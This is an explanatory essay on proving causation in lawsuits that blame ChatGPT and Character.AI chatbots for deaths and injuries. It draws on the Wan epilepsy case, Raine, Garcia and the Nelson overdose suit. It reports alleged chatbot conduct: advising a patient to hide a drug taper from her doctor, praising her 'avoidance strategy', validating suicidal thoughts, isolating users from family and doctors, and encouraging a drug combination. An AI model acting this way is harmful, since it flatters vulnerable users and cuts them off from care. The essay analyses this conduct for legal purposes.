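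No court had tested the last claim when the parents filed the suit. An OpenAI spokesperson called the death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Its withdrawal may matter for the changes to ChatGPT that her parents want the court to order, but it has no bearing on what caused her death.

### Would she have stopped anyway?

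Wan raised the idea of a lower dose herself. Her father knew that she had sometimes changed her medicines on her own. When he urged her in early February to listen to her doctors, she replied that they didn't care how the side effects affected her life. So she might have cut the dose even without ChatGPT.

However, she was far from certain. The New York Times found at least 158 occasions when she expressed worry about reducing the drug. After she had stopped taking it, she asked whether she should go back on it and reduce it more slowly, and ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day. Since she was asking, she may well have been open to a different answer. She had also first asked about lowering the dose, so even if she would have done that without the chatbot, she might not have stopped completely.

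Wan's past behavior would be useful evidence only if a court knows when it happened. She began using ChatGPT in 2023. In 2025 it helped her ask her epilepsy specialist for a different antidepressant at a very low dose. When he doubted that so little would work, ChatGPT suggested that she let him prescribe what he thought was right and then start at a lower dose on her own. It also agreed that she could split the tablets without telling him. What she did after such conversations is poor evidence of what she would have done without an assistant. Pharmacy records and doctors' notes from before 2023 would be better, especially if they showed whether she returned to the full dose after a bad seizure.

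### Would a doctor have stepped in?

Wan's specialist told The New York Times that, given her history, he would not have considered taking her off lamotrigine. If he had known about the plan, he would almost certainly have objected. He might also have been able to suggest another way to deal with the side effects.

Her primary-care doctor had a chance to find out on 29 January, about halfway through the schedule. According to the complaint, ChatGPT advised her before the appointment not to mention the plan, so this advice could have caused her silence. It praised her "very robust avoidance strategy" only after she had declined the blood test, so the praise can't have caused the refusal, though it could have encouraged her to keep the secret afterwards.

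OpenAI could reply that the secrecy was Wan's own idea, since she asked in 2025 about splitting tablets without telling her doctor. She also might not have followed a doctor's advice, as she didn't follow her father's. But a doctor, unlike her father, could have told her what a blood test showed or offered a different treatment.

### Would she have died anyway?

Doctors diagnose sudden unexpected death in epilepsy when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly and they find no other cause. People who take their medicine can die this way too, and Wan was still having several seizures a month on lamotrigine. The medical examiner's finding therefore doesn't establish whether stopping the drug caused Wan's death.

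Other evidence suggests that it may have. The low drug level supports the log's account that she had stopped, and she died only about two days after her dose reached zero. The drug's US label warns that stopping abruptly may increase seizures. For a court, the most useful figure would be how much more often similar patients die after stopping. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 die this way in a month on the drug, and 4 in 1,000 in the month after they stop. Three quarters of the deaths after stopping would then be excess. (These numbers are invented.)

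OpenAI could also point out that the label calls for reducing the dose over at least two weeks, and that ChatGPT's schedule took longer. But this guidance covers how quickly to stop, while the specialist objected to stopping at all. If Wan would have stopped overnight without ChatGPT, the gradual schedule might even have reduced her risk.

Different advice was probably most likely to change her mind near the end, when she was asking whether to resume, but by then it may have been too late for the drug to protect her. In mid-January there was plenty of time, but she was more set on the plan. Her parents therefore have a stronger case if they can rely on the whole series of conversations instead of a single reply.

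The alleged secrecy could decide the case. Suppose there was a 50% chance that Wan would have stayed on the drug without ChatGPT's advice. Suppose also that, if she had started reducing it anyway, there was a 40% chance that a doctor would have found out and persuaded her to resume in time. The chance that she would have been taking the drug in February without the advice is then 50% + (50% × 40%), or 70%. If the drug had a 75% chance of saving her, the chance that ChatGPT's advice caused her death is 52.5%, just over the 50% threshold that a claimant usually has to pass. If no doctor would have found out, it would be 37.5%.

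### When the missing expert is part of the claim

A company might argue that the user's isolation, or the lack of a doctor's advice, was a separate cause of the harm. But in many of these suits, the claimants say the chatbot caused that isolation or lack of advice. If they are right, a court can't treat either as an independent cause.

Suppose 100 patients all intend to stop a medicine, and a doctor who finds out can dissuade four in five of them. Without an assistant, 80 tell their doctor, so 64 keep taking the medicine and 36 stop. Now suppose an assistant persuades 50 of those 80 not to tell. Only 30 tell their doctor, so 24 keep taking the medicine and 76 stop. The assistant has added 40 patients to those who stop, more than half of the 76, without giving anyone a new reason to stop. But if a court compares only patients whose doctors didn't know, the assistant seems to have had no effect,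 because all of those patients stop with or without it. That comparison measures marginal influence with the expert's part held fixed, so it leaves out the part of the total effect that comes from keeping doctors uninformed.

The clearest claim of this kind comes from a man who says ChatGPT diagnosed him with a nervous-system disorder and gave him a recovery plan. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT cut him off from relatives who were telling him to see a doctor, and persuaded him that he didn't need a doctor and that seeing one might kill him. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes what appears to be the same suit, in which a pastor delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

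Unlike Wan, he can testify about what he would have done, although he would be testifying after a serious illness and with a stake in the lawsuit. His relatives can also say when they urged him to see a doctor and how he responded. He would still have to prove that earlier treatment would have prevented the embolism. The family in *Doull v. Foster* failed to prove a link of this kind.

Similar claims appear in suits about suicide. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits in November 2025 and described ChatGPT as a product that isolated people from their human relationships.

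Isolation is hard to attribute to a chatbot because it can also lead people to use one. Wan's epilepsy had kept her mostly at home since before she opened her account, and ИноСМИ reports that she began talking to ChatGPT because she was lonely. By 2025 she was sending about 1,500 messages a week and calling her parents less. ChatGPT may have replaced some of those calls, or her illness may have reduced them. Phone records could show whether she began calling less before or after her ChatGPT use increased, but even a later drop could have another cause. Surveys in which some users say they skipped a doctor's visit because of AI make such replacement plausible in general, but they don't show that it happened to her.

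### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and offered to draft a note (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide*, 2025). They also allege that it kept him from turning to family and friends (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, 2025). The *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

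In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he took a medicine that can make such thoughts worse. According to OpenAI, he had also told the chatbot that people around him had ignored his requests for help. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use.

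His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant because they raise the chance that he would have died without ChatGPT. But they don't show that he would have died that April, and a person who is already at risk may be easier to influence. Someone who had lived with suicidal thoughts for years may have died because something changed. That change could have been the chatbot, the medicine or anything else that happened to him that spring.

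His parents say that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in people who could have helped, while OpenAI says that he did reach out and got no response. Both could be right about different occasions. A court would need evidence from the people he might have told, because his messages contain only his own account of how they reacted.

The 100 referrals are evidence that ChatGPT sometimes pointed him toward help, but the count doesn't measure their effect. Even many referrals might make little difference if one message at a crucial moment persuaded him to tell nobody. A few harmful replies also don't prove that the conversations as a whole made him worse.

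The parents also say that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their claim suggests a specific alternative, in which ChatGPT ended those conversations. The causal question is then what Adam would have done in that case. He might have talked to his parents, gone to another website or told nobody.

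### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company's app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Garcia alleged that her son had become dependent on the chatbots and had withdrawn from the people and activities around him.

The company mainly argued that the US Constitution protected what the chatbots wrote as free speech. That defense could have ended most of the case, whatever had caused the death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. Courts generally assume at that stage that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbots had caused the suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury could consider the other influences on Sewell. The settlement isn't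 evidence about causation either, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

### Other illnesses, other substances and other people

Claimants in newer suits often include the other causes in their own account. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder says that he told ChatGPT about his delusions and that it drove him deeper into them. He is suing over the way the chatbot allegedly worsened an illness he already had. By contrast, Fortune (2025) reports that the seven suits of November 2025 claim ChatGPT harmed some users who had no earlier mental health problems. That makes it easier to argue that these users would otherwise have been safe, although an illness can begin unnoticed and without a chatbot.

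The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, say that ChatGPT encouraged him to combine drugs. According to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), their complaint attributes the death to the combination of two drugs and alcohol. If removing any one of the three would have saved him, each was a but-for cause, and the parents don't have to show that one of them was deadly by itself. It is harder to tell whether he would have taken the same combination without the chatbot. OpenAI replied that he had used an earlier version and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

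In June 2026 another parent sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had not done enough to prevent their child's suicide, as Washenko (2026) reports in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*. The result of such a claim can depend on what the chatbot's behavior is compared with. A chatbot that only listened might have had no effect compared with no chatbot, but the user might have survived if it had persuaded them to call a helpline. The second comparison is usually the relevant one in court if the company had a duty to do more.

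Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. A court could accept this argument without deciding how much ChatGPT influenced the gunman.

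### What chat logs can prove

A chat log can show who first suggested a plan, what the chatbot recommended and whether its advice changed, so that these questions don't depend on memory. In Wan's case, 凤凰网 reports that ChatGPT at first suggested consulting a doctor, but over hours of conversation began to praise her instead for managing the medicine herself. When she said she distrusted doctors, it told her that their advice often comes from a wish to avoid risk.

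Either side can quote a long chat log selectively. A complaint that quoted 100 of Wan's 270,000 messages would contain less than 0.04% of them, and OpenAI could quote a different 100. Counts can also mislead. Wan's 158 expressions of worry suggest that she was unsure, and the 100 referrals in Adam Raine's conversations suggest that ChatGPT did not only encourage him, but neither count shows what the user would have done if ChatGPT had replied differently. It would be fairer for experts to classify every relevant message under rules that both sides had agreed on before seeing the results.

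Logs also leave out most of the other influences. Wan's log shows what she typed about her father's phone call, but not necessarily what he said. The missing information would have to come from doctors' notes, phone records and testimony. Other evidence can also show whether users did what they told the chatbot they were doing, as the blood test does fairly well in Wan's case.

Experts can partly reconstruct the alternative by sending a user's messages to another version of the chatbot. If a safer version refuses to write a schedule, that is good evidence that OpenAI could have built one that refused. Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT was less likely to refuse to give her medical advice because she wrote in Chinese. Experts could test this by sending the same questions many times in Chinese and English and comparing the answers.

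But this works well only for the first reply. Wan's second message depended on the chatbot's answer, and nobody knows what she would have written after a refusal. She might have called her specialist, rephrased the question until she got a schedule, or tried another chatbot. An AI could simulate her response, but simulated patients have been a poor guide to how real people use medical chatbots. Calculating limits on the probability of necessity requires data on similar people who did not get the advice, which no log contains.

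### Why the lawsuits don't give a rate of harm

The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated suits against the company in San Francisco. One, brought by the father of a 15-year-old, was among three that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced that October. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that families there are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

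The number of suits doesn't measure how often chatbots cause harm. To sue, a family has to find the conversations, suspect that they mattered and find a lawyer willing to take the case. Many harmed users will never get that far, and some people who do sue may be wrong about the cause. People whom a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor in time have no reason to sue.

Suppose that 100 people in a large group would die in a given year without a chatbot. With one, 20 of them get help and survive, but the chatbot causes 10 other people to die, so 90 people die in total. All 90 families might find troubling conversations and sue, although the chatbot caused only 10 of the deaths and prevented 20 others. The families of those 10 people would still have good claims, because a benefit to other users doesn't cancel the harm to a particular person.

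An allegation is also not independently confirmed just because many complaints repeat it. The same few law firms have brought many of the suits, and they reuse arguments. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 shared lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in their complaints. Many of the private suits also concern GPT-4o, the model Wan used. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the day before a family friend found her body. Even a reliable rate of harm for that model might not apply to its successors.
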